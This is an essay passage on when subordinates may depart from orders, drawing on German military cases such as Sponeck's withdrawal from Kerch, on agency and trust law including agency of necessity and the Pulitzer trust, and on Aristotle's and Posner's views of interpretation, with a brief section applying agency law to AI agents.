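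The battalion commander can also expect more judgement from the captain than a lawgiver can expect from a passer-by. He chose the captain and gave him authority over a company, while a law applies to everyone, including people with poor judgement. But Aquinas's reason for consulting authority applies to both the captain and the passer-by, since neither has the final say about the common purpose. Aquinas's exemption would not cover a captain who leaves the hill to pursue an opportunity he has spotted, because he writes only of danger.

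### Why a better idea is not a failed plan

Sonnenberger's test question can permit too many departures from orders if a subordinate takes it literally. Suppose that at two in the afternoon the captain notices an unmapped ridge half a kilometre to the east with a slightly better view of the road. If the battalion commander had known about the ridge, he would probably have chosen it and so given a different mission. Yet nothing has gone wrong on the hill, and the company can still stop the enemy on the road.

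In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why people are right to be slow to reconsider their plans. They have too little time and reasoning power to weigh every option afresh at every moment. A plan lets them settle a question in advance and move on. It also lets them coordinate, because they and others can later count on what they have decided. Someone who reconsidered whenever a new option turned up would lose both benefits. Bratman thinks a reasonable person has habits of reconsidering in some circumstances and not in others, and that we should judge those habits by how well they work over time. It can therefore be reasonable to stick to a plan even when reconsidering it would have led to something better.

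Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack developed the idea for software agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). In their design, an agent normally ignores options that conflict with its plan, but considers them if an event is important enough. Deciding which events should count is difficult because the agent must avoid wasting time on needless reconsideration without missing events that should change its plan.

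Bratman was writing mainly about a person's own plans, but the case for stability is stronger when the plan belongs to a superior, because more people have arranged their actions around it. If the captain moves to the ridge, he loses his trenches and spends half an hour with his company in the open. The mortar crews believe that his soldiers are on the hill and that any troops on the ridge are the enemy's. The captain might gain a better view, but the battalion commander could no longer plan on the company staying where he put it.

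So the captain should ask the test question about the reason for the mission. An assumption the mission depends on has to turn out false, as it does when the column leaves the road. Thinking of a mission his commander would have liked better isn't enough, though he can suggest the ridge over the radio if he has time. *Truppenführung* set much the same standard for a leader's own decisions. He was not to deviate from them "without a grave reason", though clinging to a decision could also be a mistake in war.

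Erwin Rommel's advance in May 1940 is a hard case for this view. His division had crossed the river Meuse, and he had orders to reinforce and secure the bridgehead, which the French might still counterattack. Instead he attacked for two days with whatever forces he had, opening a narrow path 120 kilometres deep behind the French lines and losing contact with his superiors. The reason for his orders still held, but he had found something better to do, and it worked. Sonnenberger cites the military historian Dirk Oetting, who thinks the success justified Rommel's action, and he adds that the German army generally encouraged such independence or at least accepted it within limits.

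Bratman's approach suggests a less generous verdict on Rommel, because one success is weak evidence of the habit behind it. If every division commander left his bridgehead whenever he saw an opening, nobody could plan to cross a bridgehead the next day. Rommel could perhaps argue that he had the kind of extraordinary opportunity that Sonnenberger places beyond the intent, but he would need to show that he had no time to ask.

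### Sponeck's withdrawal from Kerch

In December 1941 Lieutenant General Hans Graf von Sponeck commanded the German troops around Kerch, at the eastern end of the Crimean Peninsula. His task was to protect the rear of General Erich von Manstein's Eleventh Army, which was besieging Sevastopol in the west. On Christmas night, according to McTaggart, Manstein's headquarters received a report of Soviet forces in the Kerch Strait. The report did not include their size, and Manstein expected only minor raids.

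The Soviets began landing near Kerch on 26 December. Sponeck's troops contained the first landings and destroyed some of the beachheads, but he asked Manstein that day for permission to withdraw to the narrow isthmus of Parpatsch, where his one infantry division could form a denser line. Manstein refused, and he refused again when Sponeck repeated the request on 28 December.

On 29 December the Soviets landed four more divisions at Feodosia, on the coast behind Sponeck. The German engineer battalion and supporting units there had no chance of stopping them. Sponeck saw that the Soviets could now encircle him and threaten the rear of the whole Eleventh Army. He broke off the battle at once, started for the isthmus and informed Manstein, who ordered him to halt. The order did not reach Sponeck's command post.

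Manstein removed Sponeck from command, and a court martial under Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, sentenced him to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to six years' imprisonment, and Sponeck was held in Germersheim. Stadt Germersheim's *Hans Graf von Sponeck* records that Heinrich Himmler had him shot on 23 July 1944, after the attempt on Hitler's life, although Sponeck had no connection with the plotters.

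When Sponeck made his decision, he had certainly received Manstein's two refusals, but Sonnenberger reports that his command had not yet received Hitler's 16 December order forbidding all withdrawals. Wesleyan University's *Grimmer-Solem's Research Sheds New Light on Celebrated German General* (2014) nevertheless describes the offence as a refusal to follow Hitler's orders.

Sponeck's lawyer argued that an officer does not deserve punishment if he has examined the matter thoroughly, concludes that his order no longer fits the situation, and replaces it with a decision that fits his superior's known intent. He proposed that the court examine three questions:

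1. What was the situation when Sponeck received the refusal?
2. How had it changed by the time he decided to depart from the order?
3. Could he assume that his decision would fit the army commander's general idea of the operation?

Sponeck does well on all three. When Manstein refused for the second time, the landings were still around Kerch and the Germans were containing some of them. A day later, four divisions were behind Sponeck. He also had good reason to think the withdrawal would serve Manstein's purpose, because his division could still protect the army's rear from the isthmus, but not if it was encircled at Kerch.

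Sponeck does less well on the condition about reaching his superior, which the lawyer's questions leave out. He told Manstein what he was doing but did not wait for an answer. The radio link to the army then failed for several hours, and Manstein later claimed that Sponeck's side had broken it deliberately to avoid another order to hold. Eberhard Einbeck, Sponeck's operations officer, said that the telephone line ran through a switchboard at Feodosia, which was by then in the Soviet beachhead. He added that the weather made radio unreliable and that the command post was short of equipment and moving over about 100 kilometres. Sonnenberger finds this explanation reasonable. But both witnesses had reason to defend their own conduct, since Einbeck had taken part in the decision and Manstein was giving his account after the war.

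The answer to the test question is mixed. Manstein ordered a halt when he heard about the withdrawal, which suggests he would have given the same mission even with the news from Feodosia. After the war, he said he had feared the army could not cope if it gave up the peninsula. According to one of his biographers, he thought retaking Kerch would require a major offensive. Sonnenberger calls his reasoning contradictory. Manstein claimed Romanian reinforcements would have been enough to counter the landing at Feodosia, but he also wrote that he had not trusted them to fight.

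Manstein's refusals should have weighed with Sponeck even after the new landing. They did not address the landing at Feodosia, but they showed that Manstein would accept considerable danger to keep Kerch. A subordinate whose superior has refused twice needs a larger change in circumstances to justify departing from an order than one whose superior has never considered the matter. The landing of four divisions behind Sponeck was probably a large enough change. Sonnenberger, judging as a professional soldier, considers Sponeck's decision "absolutely reasonable", and he reports that the Romanian leader Ion Antonescu and General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, thought so too.

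The verdict is weak evidence of whether Sponeck met the conditions. Before the hearing, Göring told one of the judges that Sponeck would be sentenced to death and then pardoned, but did not tell him the facts of the case. Even Manstein, who had removed Sponeck, defended the principle Sponeck had relied on. He wrote that he had not removed Sponeck because he acted on his own authority, since Manstein had often acted against directives himself and granted his subordinates the same right.

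The German air force later named a barracks in Germersheim after Sponeck for this one decision. The historian Erik Grimmer-Solem examined his other orders in *Selbständiges verantwortliches Handeln* (2013), an article on his command and the fate of the Jews in Ukraine. Less than three weeks before the withdrawal, Sponeck had ordered his troops to shoot captured Red Army soldiers immediately and to treat Jews in his area as partisans. The withdrawal may have been a justified departure from orders, but Sponeck is a very poor model of a soldier's conscience. The air force renamed the barracks in 2015.

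### Judging a departure before its outcome

Sonnenberger concludes from his historical examples that people can assess a departure from an order only afterwards, by whether it succeeded. He is unhappy with this because he thinks an army that demands initiative should be able to tell its officers in advance how much it will accept, so he wants it to set limits.

Judging departures by their success is a poor substitute for such limits. Suppose the captain meets every condition and marches to the ford, but by bad luck the enemy then turns around and takes the bridge by the road. He still had good reasons for going. Another captain might leave the hill because he is bored, run into the column at the ford by accident and save the battalion. If an army punished the first captain and decorated the second, it would encourage its officers to gamble.

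Sponeck's case suggests that others can judge most of the conditions without knowing the outcome. His lawyer's questions all concern what Sponeck knew on 29 December. Even if the withdrawal had ended in disaster, a court could have established when the Soviets landed at Feodosia, which troops were there to stop them, and what Manstein had said the day before. A prompt report also helps, because it records what the subordinate knows before the outcome is clear. Guderian's hidden cable left his superiors without such a record.

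Commanders can disagree about how large a change must be before it is fundamental. Manstein and Sponeck were experienced generals who both accepted that a subordinate may sometimes depart from his orders, but they disagreed about Feodosia. General rules won't remove disagreements like that, but a commander can prevent some of them by stating beforehand which assumption his order depends on. The battalion commander could have told the captain, "I'm putting you on the hill because I expect them on the road. If the main column leaves the road, the hill no longer matters."

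## What the law allows when instructions cannot be carried out

Judges usually see this problem after somebody has lost money. An agent has done something the principal never told him to do, and the principal refuses to pay for it or demands compensation. The court has to decide whether the agent had authority to act and who should bear the cost. Similar cases arise with trustees, whose instructions often come from someone who has since died.

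### What an agent has authority to do

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Its Restatements summarise American common law, and courts often follow them, though they don't have to.

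An agent has "actual authority" when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes him to act. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, this authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Whether an act falls into either category depends on what the agent reasonably understands when he decides how to act.

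If the agent knows that the principal means something particular by a phrase, that meaning governs. Suppose a wine merchant tells his buyer to get "the usual claret", and the buyer knows the merchant always means claret from one château. The buyer has no authority to buy from another, even if the rest of the trade uses the phrase more loosely. If the agent knows of no special meaning, he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, considering the context, any circumstances he has notice of, and his duty to put the principal's interests first.

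The Restatement's comments, which Kolt (2025) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, add that even an agent with detailed and clear instructions must decide what to do when the time comes to act. New facts can therefore narrow the agent's authority as well as widen it. If a shopkeeper sends an agent to order five hundred coats and the shop burns down first, the instructions still cover the purchase, but an agent who knows about the fire can hardly believe the shopkeeper still wants the coats.

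Open Casebook gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country. She may buy petrol at the principal's expense, although nobody mentioned it. If a flood closes the motorway, she can presumably take another road and pay the toll. She may not buy a games console at the principal's expense, because no reasonable person would think it helps to deliver a package.

Some acts fall outside an agent's authority even if they would make the principal richer. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* describes a hotel manager who may have a printer replenish the stationery, and perhaps alter the letterhead a little. He may not rename the hotel or commission an artist to design a new logo, and he needs express permission to sell part of the business. A new name might increase bookings, but the owner hired him to run the hotel as it is. If his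 objective were simply "making money", his authority would cover almost anything, as it would if the objective on the hill were "winning the war".

An agent can exceed her authority by doing what she was told. In one of Open Casebook's problems, a photographer authorises his business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. She understands from what he has said that she may not make other agreements that bind him. A magazine then sends a cheque with a term printed on the back that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. Endorsing cheques is her job, but she has no authority to give up his claims, so she should ask him before endorsing this one.

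According to Kolt, the law sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification, though constant questions would defeat the point of having an agent. The principal may also have left an instruction vague on purpose. *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (DeMott, 2014) suggests, in a passage Kolt quotes, that the principal may expect the agent's training to put her in a better position to decide when the time comes. The agent may use the freedom a vague instruction gives her only for the principal's benefit.

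Unlike the German army's conditions for departing from an order, Section 2.02 doesn't require an emergency or a broken telephone line. The agent is still interpreting her instructions, so she hasn't departed from them. She needs a further justification if her interpretation contradicts their plain meaning.

### Agency of necessity

An agent who disobeys instructions usually does so at his own risk. Chest of Books' *Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions* gives the example of an agent who is told to ship goods by one route and sends them by another. The agent must pay for the goods even if they are lost through an "Act of God", such as a storm. The principal had the right to choose which risk to take, though the rule seems harsh if the second route looked just as safe.

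In 1856 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted that an agent may disregard instructions if an unforeseen emergency creates extreme necessity, if he cannot possibly carry them out, or if they require him to break the law or act immorally. The court called these situations exceptional and found that none applied to the case before it. Montana first enacted an emergency rule in 1895. *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013), a section of the Montana Code Annotated, lets an agent disobey when doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is too little time to communicate with the principal.

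In an emergency, the agent may even have a duty to disobey. Chest of Books gives the example of a principal who has ordered deposits in a bank he believes to be sound. If the agent cannot reach the principal and learns that the bank is about to fail, he should not deposit the money there. According to Putney's *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, this unusual authority ends when the emergency does.

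English lawyers call authority of this kind agency of necessity, because it arises from the situation rather than from the principal's agreement. Many of the early cases concerned ships' masters, who could be weeks from the nearest instructions. The UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) recounts the voyage of the *Argos*, which carried petroleum from London to Le Havre during the Franco-Prussian War. The port was full of munitions and the authorities would not let anyone land flammable cargo. The master moved the petroleum into small boats in the outer harbour and waited as long as the authorities allowed, but nobody came for it. He took it back to London, and in 1873 the shipowners won payment for the return voyage. The court said he would have had no such authority if he could have obtained instructions.

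*Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* followed in 1874. Mr Swaffield sent his horse by rail to the station at Sandy. It arrived late at night, and the railway company lodged it at a livery stable. He did not collect it the next morning, and refused to give instructions unless the company accepted all responsibility for storing and delivering it. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued him for the stable's charges.

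The company won. Its contract to carry the horse had ended the day after the horse arrived, but it still had a duty to take reasonable care of the animal. Baron Pollock thought it would be "a manifest injustice" to impose that duty without a right to recover the cost. Chief Baron Kelly pointed out that the company's only alternative was to leave the horse at the station or on the high road, where it would endanger itself and others.

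The fur dealers in *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924) had a much weaker case. They were holding skins in London that Prager, a dealer in Bucharest, had already paid for. After the German army occupied Bucharest in 1916, the fur dealers could neither deliver the skins nor write to him. They sold the skins during the war. When Prager asked for the skins afterwards, they argued that necessity had made them his agents for the sale.

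Mr Justice McCardie was willing to apply the doctrine on land as well as at sea, and he accepted that the dealers could not have reached Prager. But he saw no need for the sale, because furs keep for years in proper storage and prices were rising. He also found that the dealers had not acted in good faith, and they had to pay Prager damages.

A textbook extract from Thomson Reuters lists four conditions for agency of necessity:

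1. Somebody has entrusted the agent with property.
2. There is a commercial necessity for the act or expense.
3. The agent finds it impossible or extraordinarily difficult to contact the owner.
4. The agent acts in good faith in the owner's interest.

The dealers met the first and third conditions but failed the second and fourth. If they had paid for cold storage and sent Prager the bill after the war, their case would have been much closer to the railway company's. The horse needed feeding every day, but the dealers could have kept the skins until Prager was able to decide what to do with them. Selling them was also the one response that he could not reverse when he came back.

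The extract uses the railway company's case as an illustration, but the company doesn't clearly meet the third condition. It could reach Swaffield but could not get a usable answer from him. The House of Lords later cleared up much of this difficulty in *The Winson*, a case from the early 1980s about wheat that salvors had rescued from a stranded ship. Lord Diplock wanted to keep the term "agent of necessity" for someone who claims to have bound an owner to a contract with a third party. Someone who has only looked after the owner's goods can recover his expenses if the owner, when told of the problem, gives no instructions. The railway company was in this second position because it had dealt with the stable on its own account.

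The conditions are strict because English law starts from the presumption that people cannot recover the cost of unrequested help. In the 2012 judgment, Lord Sumption contrasts this with many civil law systems, which allow recovery more readily. He quotes Lord Justice Bowen, who wrote in an 1886 judgment that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Without this presumption, a stranger could repaint a house while its owner was away and charge the owner for the work.

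Lord Sumption used the same line of cases to decide who should pay for a tanker's delay. Its owners had lawfully ended a charter in June 2008 because the charterer had not paid, but the charterer's oil was still on board. The ship was stuck in a Brazilian port for 2.64 days until the charterer had taken the oil back. In his view, the owners had to take care of the oil in the meantime and were entitled to the market rate of hire for doing so.

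### Equitable deviation

In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries on the settlor's terms. A trust can last for decades after the settlor's death, so its terms may become outdated when the trustee can no longer ask the settlor what to do. Courts address this problem through a doctrine called equitable deviation.

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959), a court will let a trustee depart from a term if the settlor neither knew of nor anticipated the circumstances and following the term would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes. The Uniform Trust Code (2000), a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, also requires circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, but it allows a court to change the terms if this would further the trust's purposes, even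 when the original plan has not failed.

The best-known example concerns the newspaper publisher Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911. He left shares in the company that published the New York *World* in trust for his family. His will allowed the trustees to sell shares in his St Louis newspaper company but not those in the *World* company. He urged his sons to preserve the *World* as a public institution, "from motives higher than mere gain". By 1931 the *World* papers had been losing money heavily for several years, and the losses threatened to use up the trust's property. The trustees had an offer for the papers and asked a New York court whether they could accept it.

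The judge, Surrogate James Foley, allowed the sale. He read the ban as covering the company's shares but not its assets, so the company could sell the newspapers. He also held that the court could authorise a sale in an emergency that threatened the trust. In his view, Pulitzer's main purpose was to provide his children with an income and pass the property on intact. He thought a man of Pulitzer's business sense could not have wanted his papers to continue until they ruined the trust.

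Foley's account of the purpose is open to doubt, since Pulitzer had expressly said that profit was not his highest aim. A better argument for the decision is that the ban could no longer achieve what Pulitzer had wanted from it. If the losses had continued, the trust would have run out of money and the *World* would probably have closed anyway.

Pulitzer's sons, who were among the trustees, went to court before selling. The 1959 Restatement lets a trustee act before going to court only in an emergency, or what he reasonably believes is one, and only if he has no opportunity to apply to the court. Suppose a trust forbids the sale of a railway's bonds, and the trustee hears on a Saturday that the railway will collapse on Monday morning. If he finds a buyer on Sunday, he may sell. Trustees of a newspaper that has been losing money for years have plenty of time to apply. A trustee who notices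 such losses and does nothing can also be liable for failing to apply.

### How the three doctrines compare

| | Actual authority | Agency of necessity | Equitable deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The instructions leave something open, or new facts change what they reasonably mean | An emergency calls for an act outside the agent's authority | Circumstances the settlor did not anticipate would defeat the trust's purpose |
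| Duty to consult | Ask the principal if the instructions are too unclear to act on | Contact the principal if at all practicable | Apply to the court, unless an emergency leaves no time |
| Standard of judgement | The agent's reasonable understanding when he acts | Real necessity and good faith | The court's view of the settlor's purpose, or the trustee's reasonable belief in an emergency |
| Who bears the loss | The principal, if the agent stayed within his authority; otherwise the agent | The principal, if the conditions hold; otherwise the agent | The trust, if the departure was proper; otherwise the trustee |

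The doctrines give progressively less weight to the subordinate's own judgement. An agent who reads his instructions reasonably but wrongly still has actual authority. A sincere belief that furs rot would not have protected the fur dealers, because the court decides for itself whether a sale was necessary. A trustee usually has to get the court's decision before he acts.

In all three, as in Sponeck's case, a court can judge the act without relying on its outcome. If Swaffield's horse had died of colic in the stable, the company would still have had good reason to put it there.

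### Instructions about means and prohibitions

A principal may tell an agent to ship goods to a buyer by the northern railway. If a landslide closes the line, the agent can usually infer that the principal would accept another route, because the principal chose the railway to get the goods delivered. An agent can therefore depart from an instruction about means to serve its purpose, provided he asks the principal first when he can.

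A principal who says "Do not ship the goods by sea" has already considered that option and rejected it, perhaps because he expected it to tempt the agent later. He may also have reasons unconnected with the delivery that the agent doesn't know about, such as an insurance policy that excludes sea transport. Under section 2.02, the agent cannot reasonably believe that the principal has authorised what the ban rules out, so he has no actual authority to use a ship, however much time or money it would save.

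An emergency can justify breaking even a prohibition. If an owner tells a groom never to ride his horse and the stable catches fire, the groom may ride it to safety. The Montana statute on disobeying instructions makes no exception for prohibitions. But it requires that disobedience be clearly in the principal's interest, which is much harder to show when the principal has expressly banned the act. If there is time, the agent should ask someone who can lift the ban, as the Pulitzer trustees did.

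To tell which kind of order he has, the captain should ask whether his commander considered the alternative and ruled it out. If the commander has said, "Whatever happens, keep away from the ford, because we've mined it", the captain has to find another way to protect the bridge. The grammar of an order doesn't settle which kind it is. "Don't leave the hill before dark" sounds like a prohibition, but it may mean only "hold the hill until dark".

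### Software agents

Kolt applies the law of agency to AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. In his example, a user tells one to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to sell it, so the software needs discretion, which Kolt thinks a duty of loyalty and requests for clarification could help to guide. He thinks the law could perhaps also adapt the rule that an agent may appoint a helper if the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. Other parts of the law fit badly. Section 2.02 depends on what an agent knows and understands, and researchers have no settled way of establishing this for software. Profit shares and penalties appeal to self-interest, which software arguably lacks, and they do little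 to prevent the many failures that come from incompetence in unfamiliar situations. Monitoring also takes more resources when software works faster than people and on a larger scale. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats the law as a specification of harms to avoid, rather than applying it directly to software. It proposes preventing some of these harms through engineering, such as by limiting what the software can do through the interfaces that connect it to other systems.

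## Working out what the superior would want

When Surrogate Foley let the Pulitzer trustees sell the *World*, he had to decide what Pulitzer, who had died twenty years earlier, would have wanted. The captain on the hill has to do the same for a commander who is alive but out of reach. "What he would want" can mean several things, which sometimes call for different actions.

### Three questions about one order

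A subordinate whose plan has failed can ask:

1. What did the superior mean by the order?
2. What would he have ordered if he had foreseen what has happened?
3. What would serve his goals best?

A superior's words can differ from what he meant even when nothing unexpected has happened. A federal statute required holders of certain mining claims to re-register them every year "prior to December 31" or lose them. Read literally, this makes a filing on 31 December a day late, although the drafters very probably meant the end of the year. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), six justices of the Supreme Court ruled against a family that had filed on that day. The federal appeals judge Posner (1986), in *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution*, calls it a hard case that seemed easy to those justices.

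On the hill, all three questions can have different answers. Suppose the column turns towards the ford and the captain's radio is dead. The battalion commander has often told his captains that he believes in fighting in front of a river, because once some of the enemy are across, nothing blocks their way to the bridge. This captain disagrees, and would rather wade across and defend from a wood on the far bank, where his machine guns can fire on the enemy as they struggle through the water. Suppose also that he is right.

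The commander meant the company to stay on the hill until nightfall and shoot at whatever came along the road. If he had foreseen the column's turn, he would have sent the company to the near bank of the ford, but the wood would serve his goals best.

What the commander meant is little help here, because he wasn't thinking about the ford. The captain therefore has to choose between the near bank and the wood, and he should normally choose the near bank. The battalion commander is answerable for the crossing and decides which risks to run for it. If the captain picks the wood, he replaces the commander's judgement with his own on a matter where the commander's view is known. But the captain should also consider how much the commander would have left open. Some commanders let their captains choose the position. Such a commander would have ordered the company only to stop the column at the ford,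 and the captain could then use the wood with a clear conscience.

The captain also has to decide how much his imaginary commander knows. Posner wants the interpreter to imagine what the superior would decide if he had the interpreter's knowledge as well as his own. The captain on the hill should therefore imagine a commander who knows what the captain can see of the column and what the commander already knows about the rest of the battalion. The imaginary commander should also keep his own opinions, because if the captain replaces the commander's opinion of river defence with his own, the commander will agree with whatever the captain already thinks.

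Lawyers also confuse distinct questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* distinguishes the linguistic meaning of a legal text, what the text contributes to the law, and the best resolution of a dispute. Most writers on the subject never state which they are looking for, although a good method for finding one may be a bad method for finding another. For example, a method's fairness may be irrelevant to what a sentence means but highly relevant to how a court should settle a dispute. These distinctions don't match the captain's questions exactly, but officers can make the same mistake. Two officers could argue about whether the captain "followed his commander's intent" because one is thinking of what the commander would have ordered and the other of what would have worked.

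### Aristotle on equity

The idea of asking what the rule-maker would have ordered goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10), he tries to explain how an equitable decision can be just when it departs from the law. Laws are general, and on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. When a case doesn't fit, Aristotle places the fault in the nature of practical affairs, not in the law or the legislator. The judge should correct the omission by saying "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present", and would have written into the law if he had known.

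Aristotle's judge keeps the legislator's aims and adds only the facts the legislator lacked, rather than asking what a wiser legislator would have enacted. The captain should do the same with his commander.

Where a law would be too rigid, a city can issue a decree adapted to the facts of a particular occasion. Aristotle compares such a decree to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos bent to follow the outline of a stone. An order to one company for one afternoon is much more like a decree than a law. It fails because the enemy did something after the commander gave it, not because it was too general. The captain still corrects it in the same way a judge corrects a law, and he may find this easier than the judge would. He has served under the commander and has probably heard him explain other decisions, while a judge with an old statute has usually never met the people who voted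 for it.

Aristotle also describes the equitable person, who takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. The letter of the captain's order protects him from any accusation of disobedience as long as he stays on the hill, but if he stays for that reason, he is protecting himself at the battalion's expense. By the same reasoning, he should be suspicious of departures from the order that are convenient for him. A company under shellfire may be too quick to conclude that its commander really intended it to be in the quiet village behind the hill.

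It is hard to tell a case the rule-maker overlooked from one he foresaw and decided harshly. Aristotle's formula applies to overlooked cases but gives no way to recognise them.

### Posner's garbled order

Posner compares a judge who faces an unclear statute to the commander of the lead platoon in an attack. An unexpected pillbox blocks the platoon's way. The commander can attack it head-on or try to get around it to the left, so he radios the company commander to ask which he should do. The reply begins with "Go", but the rest is garbled, and when he calls again he can't get through.

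He has received no intelligible order, but Posner thinks he would be wrong to wait. The one word that arrived shows that the company commander wanted him past the pillbox by one route or the other, and would surely rather he chose a route himself than let the attack fail. Posner thinks judges are in the same position when a statute is unclear. The legislators are their superiors and usually can't answer questions, so judges should work out what the legislators would have wanted them to do.

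The captain's order arrived complete, but the situation has since changed. Posner's analogy still applies, because he says the passage of time and changed circumstances can make orders unclear. But a subordinate who used the analogy freely could call any inconvenient order unclear. Posner limits the analogy by insisting that some orders are clear and that judges must obey them.

Posner's example is the American Constitution's requirement that a President be at least thirty-five. American lawyers recognise it as one of a family of rules, like voting and driving ages, that fix an arbitrary number so that nobody has to judge maturity case by case. Posner therefore thinks the argument that an unusually mature candidate of thirty-two should qualify, because the framers wanted maturity, is very weak. Orders can contain such numbers too. "Until dark" may well be a rough stand-in for something else,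 but a captain told to hold until 18:40 should assume that somebody chose that time for a reason.

One objection to the analogy is that a platoon commander with half an order will just do whatever he thinks best, which a judge must not do. Posner replies that the commander is still bound by his army's doctrine, and a lieutenant doesn't get to decide how the army attacks. He needs imagination to work out what his superior would want, but he may not substitute what he wants himself. Another objection is that judges and legislators often have different values. Posner points out that soldiers may not share their superiors' goals either. Judges and legislators share the job of governing the country in an orderly way, and he thinks that is enough.

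Posner is more worried by an approach that resembles his own. In teaching materials from 1958, the Harvard law professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks told courts to presume that legislators were reasonable people seeking reasonable results. A judge who took this presumption to its limit would no longer have to interpret statutes. He would treat each one as an instruction to do something sensible, and decide for himself what was sensible. Posner admits that he is exaggerating their position, since Hart and Sacks meant the presumption for cases where everything else had failed. But "He would want me to do the sensible thing" has the same problem. It sounds like a claim about the commander, but it leaves the captain to decide what is sensible, which would lead him to the wood on the far bank.

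### How far up to climb

To work out what his commander would have ordered, the captain has to consider why the commander wanted the hill. That purpose serves a broader one, which in turn serves another. The broader the purpose he acts on, the more actions it permits and the less it helps him choose among them.

| Purpose | An action it newly allows | What the captain must know to choose well |
| --- | --- | --- |
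| Hold the hill | Move a machine gun along the crest | The ground in front of him |
| Keep the enemy off the bridge | Block the ford | Where the column is going and who is already at the ford |
| Get the battalion across | Give up the bridge and bring the last companies over by the ford | Who still has to cross and what the battalion commander is doing about it |
| Win the campaign | Save his own company for next week's attack | What the brigade and its neighbours need and what the enemy will do next |

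Write A(p) for the set of actions that would serve purpose p. While the plan works, these sets nest:

A(hill) ⊂ A(bridge) ⊂ A(crossing) ⊂ A(campaign)

While the plan works, any action that holds the hill also protects the bridge, but the bridge could be protected in other ways, and the same is true of each higher purpose. A purpose guides a subordinate by ruling actions out, so higher purposes, which allow more actions, give weaker guidance. When the column turns towards the ford, staying on the hill no longer belongs to A(bridge), the set of actions that protect the bridge. The captain then has to reason from at least the next purpose up to find out what to do. If he reasons from the highest purpose, he can justify marching away from the battle.

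American courts once split over a choice of this kind. Several states had passed statutes, when only men could vote, that drew jurors from the list of eligible voters. After women gained the vote, Pennsylvania's court held in 1921 that they could serve on juries, while courts in Illinois (1926) and Massachusetts (1931) held that they could not. A judge who stays close to what the legislators had in mind would limit juries to men, while one who follows their broader purpose of treating anyone fit to vote as fit to serve would include women. Posner leans towards including women because the legislators could easily have written "men" if it had mattered to them, but he calls the argument no more than plausible.

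The captain should act on the nearest purpose that he can still serve and that still helps with the one above it. The second condition is needed because he can still hold the hill, even though doing so no longer helps protect the bridge. Protecting the bridge still helps the battalion get across, so he acts on that purpose and goes to the ford.

The amended rule also works if things get worse. Suppose enemy shells destroy the bridge while two companies are still on the near bank. Keeping the enemy off the bridge no longer serves a purpose. The next purpose up is getting the battalion across, which is still possible by the ford, so the captain should hold the ford open for those companies. The rule doesn't allow him to go up another step and decide that his own company matters more to the campaign than the other two.

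The rule works less well when serving the purpose means heavy losses. The captain may be able to get the last two trucks across the bridge by losing most of his soldiers, and under the rule he should do it, because the purpose can still be served and still has some value. He needs the higher purpose to judge when to stop. The brigade wants a battalion that can fight tomorrow, and it would rather lose two trucks than a company. It also wants the bridge standing for next week's attack. So the captain should take his aim from the nearest purpose that is still worth serving, then check one level further up that he isn't undermining what the commander there wants. This fits the American practice of telling subordinates the intent of commanders two levels up.

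The rule is ambiguous when the hill has two purposes. If an artillery observer on the crest is also directing fire for the neighbouring battalion, "the nearest purpose" could mean either one, and moving the whole company to the ford would serve one but abandon the other. The captain might leave a platoon with the observer. If he can't spare one, he has to decide which purpose his commander would have put first, and considering the broader purposes behind them may help him compare the two.

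### Interests the superior never delegated

The captain may know a good deal about what his battalion commander wants in life. Suppose the commander hopes to be given a brigade, and capturing the enemy's guns would probably get him one. A raid on the guns would then serve his interests, and he might be delighted with the result, but he never asked the captain to advance his career.

Falcone and Castelfranchi, whose types of help described the captain's four responses, also distinguish kinds of autonomy. A subordinate with executive autonomy may decide only how to carry out a complete plan. With planning autonomy, he may choose his own plan for reaching the result he was given. With goal autonomy, he may find goals of his own. The captain uses planning autonomy when he goes to the ford to protect the bridge. He would need goal autonomy to carry out the raid, even if he did it purely out of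 loyalty.

The size of a departure is therefore a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. Suppose the company leaves the hill, blocks the ford and holds it past dark until the last truck is over the bridge. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this critical overhelp, because the subordinate changes the action and does more than the superior delegated. All of this large departure serves the crossing. Sending two soldiers back for the commander's personal luggage would be a tiny departure, but it is hyper-critical help, like the raid.

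Falcone and Castelfranchi's notion of entitlement can also help in doubtful cases. A subordinate is entitled to pursue a task when it is common knowledge that the superior is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. (Common knowledge means that both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.) A battalion commander who has explained that the bridge must stay safe is unlikely to be astonished to find his company at the ford, but he would be astonished to find it among the enemy's guns.

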